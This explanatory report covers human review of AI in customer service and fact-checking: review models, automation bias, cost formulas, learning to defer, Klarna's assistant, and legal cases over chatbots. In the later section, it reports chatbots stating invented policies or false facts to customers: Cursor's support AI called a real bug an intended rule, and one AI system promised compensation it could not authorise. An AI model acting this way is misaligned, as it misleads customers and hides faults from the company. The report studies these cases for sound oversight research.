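# Human review in AI customer service and fact-checking: where people add value over automation

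## What human review is and when it is worth its cost

Human review of AI means having a person check, correct or take over an AI system's work. Companies use it when chatbots answer customers, and platforms and publishers use it when AI tools help check factual claims. Suppose a customer asks for a refund and a language model (a program that generates text) drafts the reply. A support agent might read the draft before it is sent, watch many such conversations at once and step into the ones that go badly, or read a sample of them a week later. An editor has much the same options with an AI system's draft verdict on a rumour.

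Human review, often called "human in the loop", broadly means that a person can approve, correct or take over an AI system's decision before it takes full effect. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging such oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Adding a reviewer may reduce neither, because reviewers miss errors and sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. Their time also costs money, so whether a company should add a reviewer at a given point depends partly on whether the expected benefit justifies the expense.

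### Four places for a person

The person can make the decision, with the AI system's suggestion as one input. For example, a support agent writes the reply and uses or ignores the wording the AI suggests. The customer receives nothing until the agent sends the reply, and the agent has normally read the customer's message before looking at the suggestion.

Under required approval, the AI system does the work and a person approves it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this person a "gate" because no output takes effect without their contribution, even if that is only a routine click. This saves time because approving a draft is faster than writing one, but people can start approving out of habit. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention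 to what they approve.

A supervisor, by contrast, watches answers that go out by default and can stop or replace them. Baum and Laux call this person a "switch". Approval and supervision are adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation. At the first, the computer acts if a person approves, and at the next, it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. If the person does nothing, answers are held under approval but sent under supervision. Escalation, the transfer of a case from an AI system to a person, also counts as supervision, because the chatbot runs by default and a person takes over some of its conversations. The supervisor, the software or the customer can start the transfer.

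Finally, a person can audit a sample of finished cases. This is too late to stop the answers in the sample, but the findings can be used to change the system's later behaviour through new settings or retraining. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight in less critical tasks, people reviewed the system periodically in this way. If a company holds back a day's replies for batch review, that review is not an audit, because the reviewer can still stop any of them. Baum and Laux class it as supervision with a time lag. A random audit also provides the error rate among cases that nobody else reviewed, which a company needs to work out whether the rest of its reviewing is worthwhile.

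Most sizeable organisations will want more than one of these kinds of review. Gaube and colleagues treat them as layers. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, while a system designer watches for a slow decline in the AI's performance across many patients.

Two people who review at the same point in a workflow can differ in how independent their judgement is. One approver may look up the refund policy before opening the AI's draft, while another may learn about the case only from the draft. If the draft misstates the policy, only the approver who looked it up has much chance of noticing.

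### How reviewers come to miss errors

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it usually works. The review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that it occurs when people handle several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. A help desk with a long queue fits those conditions fairly well.

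Automation bias means giving an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong output, as when a customer service agent sends an AI-drafted reply granting a refund that the policy forbids. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the system also missed, as when an editor overlooks a doubtful claim that an AI tool failed to mark. The line between automation bias and complacency is not firm. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after a run of correct performance, and linked wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency.

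Over-reliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Both terms describe what the person did without specifying why, although some researchers include a cause in the definition. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, attribute over-reliance to a mistaken belief in the system's expertise, and complacency to a more or less conscious choice to direct attention elsewhere. Their six experiments on service tasks suggested that weak accountability for checking is the main driver of complacency. The distinction matters in practice because a warning that the system makes mistakes may correct a mistaken belief, but it doesn't give an agent with forty open tickets more time to check.

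Reviewers' skills can also fade over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when they must step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI agents. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of work, such as programming, so it doesn't show how fast support agents or fact-checkers lose their skills.

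### The value of a review

A review earns something when it catches an error. It loses something when the reviewer spoils a right answer, and it costs the reviewer's time in every case. Let *e* be the share of AI answers that are wrong, *L* the loss from a wrong answer that gets through, *d* the share of errors that reviewers catch and repair, *s* the share of right answers that they spoil, *h* the harm from each spoiled answer, and *c* the cost of one review. The average value of reviewing one answer, compared with sending it unread, is

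$$V = e\,d\,L - (1-e)\,s\,h - c$$

An invented example shows how the savings from review compare with its costs. A company sends 10,000 AI-written replies, of which 2% are wrong, and each wrong reply costs it 50. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors they read, but they also spoil 1% of the right replies, and each spoiled reply costs 10. Each review costs 0.50.

| Replies reviewed (invented figures) | Errors caught | Loss avoided | Harm from spoiled replies | Cost of reviewing | Net value |
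|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 120 of 200 | 6,000 | 980 | 5,000 | +20 |
| All 10,000, at a 50% catch rate | 100 of 200 | 5,000 | 980 | 5,000 | −980 |
| The riskiest 2,000 | 84 of 140 | 4,200 | 186 | 1,000 | +3,014 |
| The other 8,000 | 36 of 60 | 1,800 | 794 | 4,000 | −2,994 |

Reviewing every reply barely breaks even. It prevents 6,000 of the 10,000 in losses but costs nearly that much. Reviewers miss 80 errors and introduce 98 of their own, so 178 faulty replies go out, compared with 200 without review. Full review comes out ahead only because a reply spoiled by a reviewer, for example through clumsy rewording, does less damage than an original error. If it did the same damage, 50, full review would lose 3,900.

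Setting *V* to zero gives the error rate at which review breaks even, (*c* + *sh*) / (*dL* + *sh*). With the figures above, that rate is 1.99%, which is why review yields so little net value at a 2% error rate.

The same reasoning applies to factory inspection. Baudin (2017) recounts a rule from the statistician W. Edwards Deming's 1986 book *Out of the Crisis* that a factory should inspect every piece if the share of defective pieces exceeds the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. For the invented company, that ratio is 0.50 / 50, or 1%. At a 2% error rate, reviewers who made no mistakes would net 5,000. The company's reviewers net 20, and the entire difference comes from the errors they miss and the ones they introduce.

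*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), on software that reads financial documents, proves a closely related formula. Review has the lower expected loss exactly when the chance that the AI is right is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the chance of an error after review, *c* is the cost of review and *L* is the loss from an error, which in this version is the same whether the AI or the reviewer made it. If the threshold is zero or below, because review is expensive or the reviewer is poor, review is not worthwhile on these grounds at any level of AI accuracy. Because losses, costs and reviewers vary by type of case, no single confidence threshold will generally suit all cases. The paper also notes complications that the model leaves out, including delay in the queue and differences in skill between reviewers.

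### How often, where, and how many

Each company has to estimate prices such as *L* and *c* for itself. The rest of the result depends mostly on how often the AI errs, whether anyone can tell in advance where its errors are, and how many of those errors people catch.

A falling error rate weakens the case for reviewing every output, even if the reviewers stay as good as they were. If the invented company's AI improved from 2% wrong to 1%, full review would go from a gain of 20 to a loss of 2,990. Accuracy is the figure companies are most likely to have. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, contends that every pilot reports accuracy, but almost none reports whether the system signals when it is wrong and whether a reader can trace its citations, which determine the burden of review. The time checking takes relative to doing the work also matters. A tool can be worthwhile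 even if a person checks every output when checking is much faster than producing, as in copying fields out of a form, but not when checking takes nearly as long as deciding.

Knowing which replies were likely to contain errors made the biggest difference in the table. Reviewing 2,000 replies picked at random would have netted the company 4 instead of 3,014. When nothing distinguishes one reply from another, each review has the same expected value, so it makes sense to review all of them or none. A risk score splits the replies into a group with 7% errors, well above the break-even rate, and a group with 0.75%, well below it.

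A partial check of a single document can also be worthwhile if the checker has some idea where to look. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had a language model review AI drafts with planted errors. The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check of 27 minutes saved time on average once more than 4.5% of drafts were defective. With one lookup, the reviewer caught 32% of the defects, compared with the 15% a random lookup would have found. With three lookups, it caught 48%. The test covered only one AI reviewer, so it is not direct evidence about people.

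A drop in the catch rate from 60% to 50% cost the invented company 1,000 under full review. With good targeting, the catch rate can be much lower. Reviewing the riskiest 2,000 replies would break even if people caught only 17% of the errors. The example assumes that reviewers do as well on the risky replies as on the others. They may do worse if the replies that are hard for the AI are also hard for people.

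*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flags, then varies each rate separately. With either rate lowered to 60%, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target through AI-flagged review alone, compared with 21 when either was raised to 100%. The rates are assumptions, not observations of caseworkers, but the results show that poor correction by reviewers can reduce the benefit of good detection. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number of jurisdictions reaching the target to between 24 and 27, because it could find errors the AI had missed.

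### Chow's rule and learning to defer

A company that wants people to review only the risky cases needs a rule for sorting cases as they arrive. The common rule is confidence-based routing, in which the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and sends the rest to people. Confidence here is a score that estimates the probability that the AI's answer is right. The score is calibrated if answers scored at 80% are right about 80% of the time.

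The formal rule for when a machine should hand over a case comes from pattern recognition. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for a machine that may decline to answer, and showed how its error rate relates to how often it declines. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states that the machine should decline whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of declining. If a wrong answer loses 50 and a handover costs 0.50, the machine should hand over any case where its chance of error is above 1%, which is Deming's ratio applied to a single reply.

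*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of case. An overconfident chatbot will keep cases that it should pass to reviewers, and even careful reviewers can't help with cases they never see.

Chow's rule also assumes that the next decision-maker always gets the answer right, a special case that *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) sets out formally. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped that assumption and called the result learning to defer: the system takes into account how good the person is at the case in hand. Their example is a melanoma detection program that is inaccurate on one unpigmented form of the disease and has low confidence in those cases. Chow's rule would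 send them to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the program should answer despite its low confidence. Similarly, if a person is biased against some group, a less biased program should pass them fewer of that group's cases.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, split the job into two learned parts, a classifier that answers and a "rejector" that chooses between the classifier and the expert. If all errors are equally serious and handing over a case carries no penalty, the ideal rejector gives each case to whichever is more likely to be right. A chatbot with a 70% chance of being right about a baggage rule should then answer if the available agents get such questions right 60% of the time.

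People's accuracy varies over time, which complicates comparing them with automation. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's own system tracks an expert's recent record and passes them fewer cases when their accuracy drops. In tests with simulated experts, it outperformed a version that did not account for time. However, it depends on feedback that is scarce in practice, because it can measure a person's accuracy only on the cases it passes to them, and only after someone has verified the answers.

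Confidence-based routing is a cruder version of the same idea because it considers only how likely the AI is to be right, not how likely a person is. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used it for fact-checking and found complementarity, meaning that people and AI together did better than either alone. Routing can achieve this only if people are more accurate than the AI when the AI is unsure, and a company has to measure that before it sets the confidence threshold.

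## Replacing support agents or assisting them: Klarna and a software company's help desk

In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began sending most of its customer service chats to an AI assistant. People often say that it replaced its staff with AI and came to regret it. A few years earlier, an American business software company gave its human agents AI suggestions but left the replies to them. Three economists studied that help desk using a comparison group. Klarna has published no such comparison, so there is better evidence for assisting agents than for replacing them.

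### Klarna's launch claims

Klarna announced the assistant on 27 February 2024, after a month of use. According to its press release, printed in FF News as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna reported that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents and resolved their errands in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. The company expected a $40 million gain (Fortune, 2024). The assistant could also manage refunds and returns, according to the website of OpenAI, whose models Klarna used.

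Klarna could measure the number of chats, their length and customer satisfaction directly. But the 700 agents and the $40 million are estimates of what would have happened without the AI, and the release does not explain how Klarna calculated them. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for some 2,600 full-time agents. The figure of 700 makes sense if each agent handled nearly four chats at once, if the 11 minutes included waiting, or if the AI mostly took short chats.

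That last possibility also affects the comparison of times. Suppose, as a made-up example, that two-thirds of chats are simple and take an agent 5 minutes, while the rest take 23. The average is 11 minutes. If the AI takes all the simple chats and finishes them in 2 minutes, it saves 3 minutes on each one, but comparing its time with the old average would suggest a saving of 9. Satisfaction scores have the same problem. If people are left with the harder and angrier cases, an AI system that only matches their average score may be doing worse than they would have done on the chats it handles.

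The fall in repeat inquiries may be the most informative figure because it bears on whether the assistant solved the problem, which speed and satisfaction don't establish. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, AI help for human agents shortened chats and raised ratings but did not lower the three-day retrial rate, the share of customers who came back about the same issue within three days. Klarna's release doesn't give a follow-up period for its 25% figure or identify the group of customers behind the comparison. Klarna could have resolved most of these doubts by sending a random sample of customers to human agents during the same month and comparing how many in each group had to ask again.

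### The change of course in 2025

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had weighed too heavily in how the company organised its support, and that quality had suffered. A Ukrainian account of the interview, Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, describes a pilot in which human agents work remotely and log in on demand, like Uber drivers. The pilot had two agents at the time, and Klarna planned to recruit students, people in rural areas and keen users of its app. Siemiatkowski also said customers should know that they could always speak to a person.

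Klarna did not quantify the loss of quality, so its admission is about as hard to check as its launch claims. Later retellings add detail, such as IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* (2026), which describes the chatbot as handling routine inquiries well but doing poorly on cases that needed judgement or empathy. That is plausible and would fit with satisfaction scores that looked fine on average, but Klarna has not published results by type of case that would confirm it.

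There is little sign that much work went back from the AI to people, as a reversal would normally imply. In 2025 Klarna still put the assistant's share of chats at about two-thirds, the same as in its first month. CXM (2025) reported that on an earnings call that November, Siemiatkowski raised the estimate of the AI's work from the equivalent of 700 agents to 853. The AI could have done this 22% more work without taking a larger share of chats, because Klarna was growing. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2025 Results* (2025) show 31% more active customers than a year earlier, although some came from Stocard, an app Klarna had absorbed.

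Siemiatkowski also put the savings at about $60 million. If that is the total since the launch about 21 months earlier, savings ran somewhat below the pace of the original estimate of $40 million for 2024 alone. If it is a yearly figure, they ran well above that pace.

When Klarna resumed hiring for support, it still expected its total workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year, according to Mezha. In early 2026 Siemiatkowski forecast that the company would have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, mostly because it would not replace people who leave. The jobs he expected to last because they depend on human connection were those of staff who deal with retailers such as Nike, as Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports.

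It is probably most accurate to say that Klarna reversed its hiring policy for support but kept the division of labour between AI and people. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) describes the same division, with automated systems handling routine inquiries and people handling complicated ones. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* makes clear that the "Klarna AI-assistant" announced in November 2026 is a different product, a personal assistant for shopping and bookings, so its launch is not evidence for or against the support chatbot.

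### Klarna's support costs

Klarna's accounts are a better guide than its announcements, although they report customer service and operations as a single item. The annual figures below come from its share-sale prospectus, as quoted by the newsletter Fintech Takes, and the half-year figures come from its *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026).

| Period | Customer service and operations cost | Change | AI assistant |
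|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287m | | Not launched |
| 2023 | $240m | −16% on 2022 | Not launched |
| 2024 | $203m | −15% on 2023 | Launched early in the year |
| First half of 2025 | $102m | Level with the 2024 average | In use; hiring of human agents resumes |
| First half of 2026 | $112m | +10% on first half of 2025 | In use |

Costs fell by $47 million in the year before the launch and by $37 million in the year after it. Fintech Takes concludes that generative AI may have contributed less than Klarna's pitch to investors implied. The $37 million is close to the $40 million that Klarna had forecast, but something other than the assistant had cut costs by even more the year before, and may still have been reducing them. But cuts of that kind tend to run out, so without the assistant, costs might have stopped falling in 2024 or risen with the number of customers. The accounts can't show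 what would have happened.

Klarna's saving lasted in the sense that its spending on support and operations in the first half of 2026 was far below the 2022 rate, even though it had much more business. But that spending had begun to rise again. In the second quarter of 2026 it was $58 million, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier. Revenue rose 27% over the same period, or 18% without the $69 million that Klarna booked from selling consumer loans, a kind of income it did not have in the earlier quarter. Hiring more human agents could explain the higher spending, but so could a larger bill for AI, a weaker dollar or more customers with questions.

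Klarna's headcount appears in most versions of the story, but it is a worse measure of what happened to support agents. Banking Dive reports that Klarna had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, a decline the company attributed partly to AI. But Klarna outsources its customer service work, as Fortune (2024) pointed out that August. The "700 agents" were therefore largely other companies' employees, and Klarna's headcount would not show any jobs they lost. The 2023 decline also came before the assistant existed.

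### Other companies

Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a clearer reversal. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised and accepted that the jobs had not been redundant. By the bank's own figure, the system had removed only about nine calls per working day for each job to be cut. The bank had counted the calls the system answered and paid too little attention to the work that remained. This is an easy mistake to make with a containment rate, the share of contacts that end without reaching a person.

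Other companies have reported reductions without a reversal on that scale. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let it reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Some of the displaced staff moved to other jobs in the company. Salesforce sells the AI product he was describing, so it has a commercial reason to report success, and a single statement can't show whether the reduction will last. Klarna's claims can be compared with several years of its accounts.

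Ingka, which runs most Ikea stores, instead retrained many of the employees whose work its chatbot took over as interior design advisers, according to IBTimes UK. The chatbot handles about 47% of customer service inquiries. Ingka reported €1.3 billion in revenue from interior design in 2024, though that figure doesn't measure what the retrained staff added, since Ingka may have sold much of the same furniture anyway. Still, the example shows that a company can automate nearly half its inquiries and give many of the agents other work.

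Estimates of how often companies rehire for jobs they cut because of AI vary considerably. The staffing firm Robert Half, which makes its money from hiring, surveyed 2,000 American hiring managers, and 32% said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. IBTimes UK cites a CNBC figure of about half, but only among companies that had replaced employees with AI. Neither figure is specific to customer service, and a manager who rehired one person counts the same as one who rehired a department. The Robert Half survey is more useful for the reasons managers gave. Of those who had rehired, 38% said the AI needed more human oversight or quality control than they had expected.

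### AI suggestions for human agents

The American software company left its agents in charge of every reply. They answered technical questions from small businesses by chat. An AI tool monitored each conversation and suggested wording or links to documentation, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on the company's past chats, labelling those by the best agents so that its suggestions would resemble theirs.

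Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, analysed about 3 million of these chats by 5,172 agents, from 2020 and 2021. The company introduced the tool in stages, mostly over the winter of 2020–21, so for months some agents had it while others did the same work without it. The economists compared how much each group's output changed. If, to use invented figures, agents with the tool went from 2.0 resolved issues an hour to 2.4, while those without it went from 2.0 to 2.1 because the product had become easier to support, the tool's effect would be the 0.4 gain minus the 0.1 gain, or 0.3 issues an hour. Klarna's comparison of 11 minutes with 2 has no second group, so the effect of other changes can't be subtracted in this way.

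The company did not choose at random who received the tool first. If it had favoured teams that were already improving, the method would overstate the tool's effect. The economists checked for this by tracking productivity month by month before and after each agent got access, and found no sign that the gains had started before agents had the tool.

On average, access to the tool raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15%. Agents finished chats faster, could handle more at a time, and resolved a slightly larger share of them. That increase would let a company answer the same number of customers with 13% fewer agents, so assistance can reduce staffing too, though by much less than Klarna claimed for its assistant.

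The tool's effect varied widely between agents. Those with less skill or experience resolved about 30% more issues per hour. An agent with two months' experience and the tool did about as well as one with more than six months' experience without it. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports in its literature review that the 2023 draft found no significant benefit for the most skilled agents. The published version is a little less favourable, with small gains in speed and small declines in quality for this group.

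A likely explanation is that the tool passed on the habits of the best agents. *Generative AI in Action* interprets the evidence the same way. New agents received wording that would otherwise have taken them months to learn, while the best agents saw suggestions modeled on what they already wrote. The economists suggest that the prompts may have distracted these top agents, or led them to send an adequate suggestion when they would have written something better. The second possibility is close to over-reliance, although a suggestion can do harm without being wrong if it is worse than what the agent would have written alone.

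A company could give the tool to new agents first and let experienced ones turn it off. It would still need the experienced agents, because the tool learned from their chats. If they leave or write fewer of their own replies, later versions will have fewer good chats to learn from.

The study also offers some evidence that people don't lose their skills when a machine helps them. During outages, when the tool stopped making suggestions, agents who had used it still did better than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned from the suggestions, at least over a period of months. However, these agents wrote or approved every reply, so the result may not hold for people who only supervise an AI system.

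### What has changed since 2021

The tool in the study used a model from the GPT-3 family, which OpenAI released in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. It could suggest text, but it couldn't hold a conversation by itself or issue a refund. By 2024, Klarna's assistant did both. The 15% result therefore comes from an early system, and today's AI may add more to an agent's work.

A better model would not necessarily increase the gain for every agent. Its suggestions might become good enough to help the best agents, or it might do so well alone that a person adds little. The Alibaba experiment offers more recent evidence on the first possibility, and there too the AI hurt top performers by disrupting the way they worked. The software company's chats were longer and more technical than Alibaba's, but the similar findings make it harder to attribute the earlier result entirely to an old model.

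The agents' work has also changed since 2020, when the software company's agents received both simple and hard questions. At a company like Klarna, the chatbot now handles many of the simple ones and people handle the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the AI's suggestions helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom met but which appeared often enough in past chats for the tool to have learned from them. The tool had little data on very rare problems. If most chats that reach a person today involve very rare problems, agents may benefit less from the AI's suggestions than the 2020 figures imply, and new agents will have fewer easy chats to learn from.

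## Chatbots that stated false company policy: Air Canada and Cursor

Companies readily let chatbots answer questions about company rules because the answers are usually already on a web page. But customers spend money based on these answers. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger a refund rule that contradicted the airline's policy, and in April 2025, an AI support agent at the software company Cursor invented a login policy. Both answers sounded factual, and the customers had little reason to doubt them.

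### Air Canada's bereavement fares

This account comes from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, using a refund form. But the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

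Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return flight for C$845.38. On the day of the first booking, Moffatt phoned the airline, and an employee quoted a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed on the call whether the fare could be claimed afterwards.

Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, and months of emails followed. On 5 February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and pointed out the link. The employee said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay the refund.

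Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and he called it "a remarkable submission". News reports often describe his summary as Air Canada's own claim. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

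Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement. The customer must also have reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. It was debatable whether Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, since the correct rule was one click away. Rivers found that it was, because customers cannot know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

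He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages seem to be $10 too low, because the decision lists the total price of the two flights as $1,630.36, but the fares add up to $1,640.36.

The Air Canada case may not have involved AI, although it is famous as an AI case. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes an Air Canada spokesperson who said the airline developed the chatbot before generative AI was available. The tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, a note from the law firm McMillan, raises the possibility that its answers were scripted. If they were, a person probably wrote the false sentence, and every customer who asked the same question would have seen it.

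### Cursor's login policy

Cursor is an AI coding tool from the start-up Anysphere. In April 2025 some users were logged out whenever they switched between devices. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that those who contacted support got an email from "Sam" describing the logouts as expected behaviour under a new policy. "Sam" was an AI system, and Cursor had no such policy. eWeek quotes one of the emails, which described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature.

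A user posted about the reply on Reddit and Hacker News, two discussion sites popular with programmers. According to dev.ua, other users took it as official confirmation of the rule, and several announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions. They thought the rule was bad for people who work on several machines. A Cursor representative corrected the error on Reddit three hours later.

Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised. He explained that slow connections could trigger a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on the order in which two processes finish, and that this created unwanted sessions and logged people out (Slashdot, *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, reproduced from The Register). The customers had reported a real bug, and the AI had told them that the product was working as intended. An invented policy like this angers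 customers and can also delay the repair, because people stop reporting a fault once they believe it is deliberate.

Cursor fixed the bug, refunded the user who reported it and began labelling AI replies to support emails. It kept AI as the "first filter" for those emails. The label gives customers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show them which replies are false. Cursor also used AI to handle support tickets from its own employees, and by December 2025 Truell was saying that it handled about 80% of them, according to Fortune's *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (2025). That figure does not cover customers.

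### Liability for what a chatbot says

A small-claims decision carries little weight in other courts, but a higher court in Germany has since reached a similar result. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose directors are doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and has published the judgment. When someone asked whether the two men were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the company's chatbot had answered yes. In reply to a second question, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine, a title that does not exist in Germany. Neither man had completed specialist training.

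Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could have foreseen its answers, and that customers know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles. The court held that the answers were the company's own commercial conduct because it ran the chatbot and could control it, as the ease of the later fix showed. It also found that many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. The court added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot to talk to customers if they distrusted its answers. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

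*The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), an article by the law firm DLA Piper, suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were. That fits the German case better than the Canadian one. Air Canada was found liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, and it gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot and reviewed its answers might have a better defence. In the German case, Aesthetify could not escape liability by arguing that the error was unforeseeable. The Hamm court added that Aesthetify would have lost even under a duty of care, because patients would obviously ask about qualifications.

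DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States. But California has passed a law, AB 316, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

It is less clear how a label such as Cursor's affects a company's liability. In National Magazine, the technology lawyer Barry Sookman asks whether a customer who knows an answer comes from an unreliable AI can reasonably rely on it. The Hamm court rejected a similar argument, but it was applying unfair competition law, where the test was whether the statement could mislead an average consumer into making a decision.

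A Chinese court sided with the AI provider in a case with different facts. In June 2025 a user named Liang asked an AI system about a university. It described a campus that didn't exist and, when Liang produced evidence against it, promised to compensate him if it was wrong. He sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI cannot make a legally binding promise by itself, and that the developer had not authorised it to make one for the company. Gowling WLG, a law firm, describes the Chinese approach as based on fault. Liang had asked about a university unconnected to the developer, whereas Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares, so a Chinese retailer could not safely assume that the ruling covers its support chatbot. The tribunal also compensated Moffatt for relying on a false statement, which didn't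 require a binding promise, and the sum was roughly the refund the chatbot had described.

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance calls for a human in the loop who actively checks that the agent's decisions are correct. Its examples for refunds and customer queries are less demanding, closer to an audit than to approval of every reply. In these examples, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews the exchanges, and the business quickly corrects the prompts or workflows if there is a problem.

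### Which controls would have caught the errors

Having a person approve each reply is expensive. A company can instead restrict the chatbot to quoting approved text, limit what it may grant customers, or alert staff when many customers report the same odd answer. It can also test the chatbot on likely questions before launch, as the CMA advises. The table below is analysis based on the published facts. Neither the tribunal nor the companies assessed these controls.

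| Control | Air Canada's refund rule | Cursor's login policy |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each reply | Probably, if the reviewer checked the policy page | Probably, if the reviewer knew the product's rules |
| The chatbot only quotes approved text | Yes, if the text came from the policy page; no, if the false sentence was itself an approved script | Yes, because there was no such policy to quote |
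| A limit on what the chatbot may grant | No | No |
| An alert when many customers report the same answer | Too late for Moffatt, but it might have helped later customers | Too late for the first users, but it could have reduced the number affected |
| Tests on likely questions before launch | Probably | Probably not, because the question arose from a new bug |

Quoting approved text is a stricter control than having a chatbot learn from it. Aesthetify said its chatbot had learned only from the company's own web pages and FAQs, and both sides agreed that these contained no false claim about the directors. A language model can still combine correct passages into a false sentence. To prevent that, the software has to show the passage itself. But a chatbot that only quotes can't answer questions the approved text doesn't cover, so more customers will need a person.

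Aesthetify's fix was cruder. It told the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that suppressed the word in replies. This stopped the false answers, but the company had also advertised staff who were specialists, and the filter would presumably block true answers about them too.

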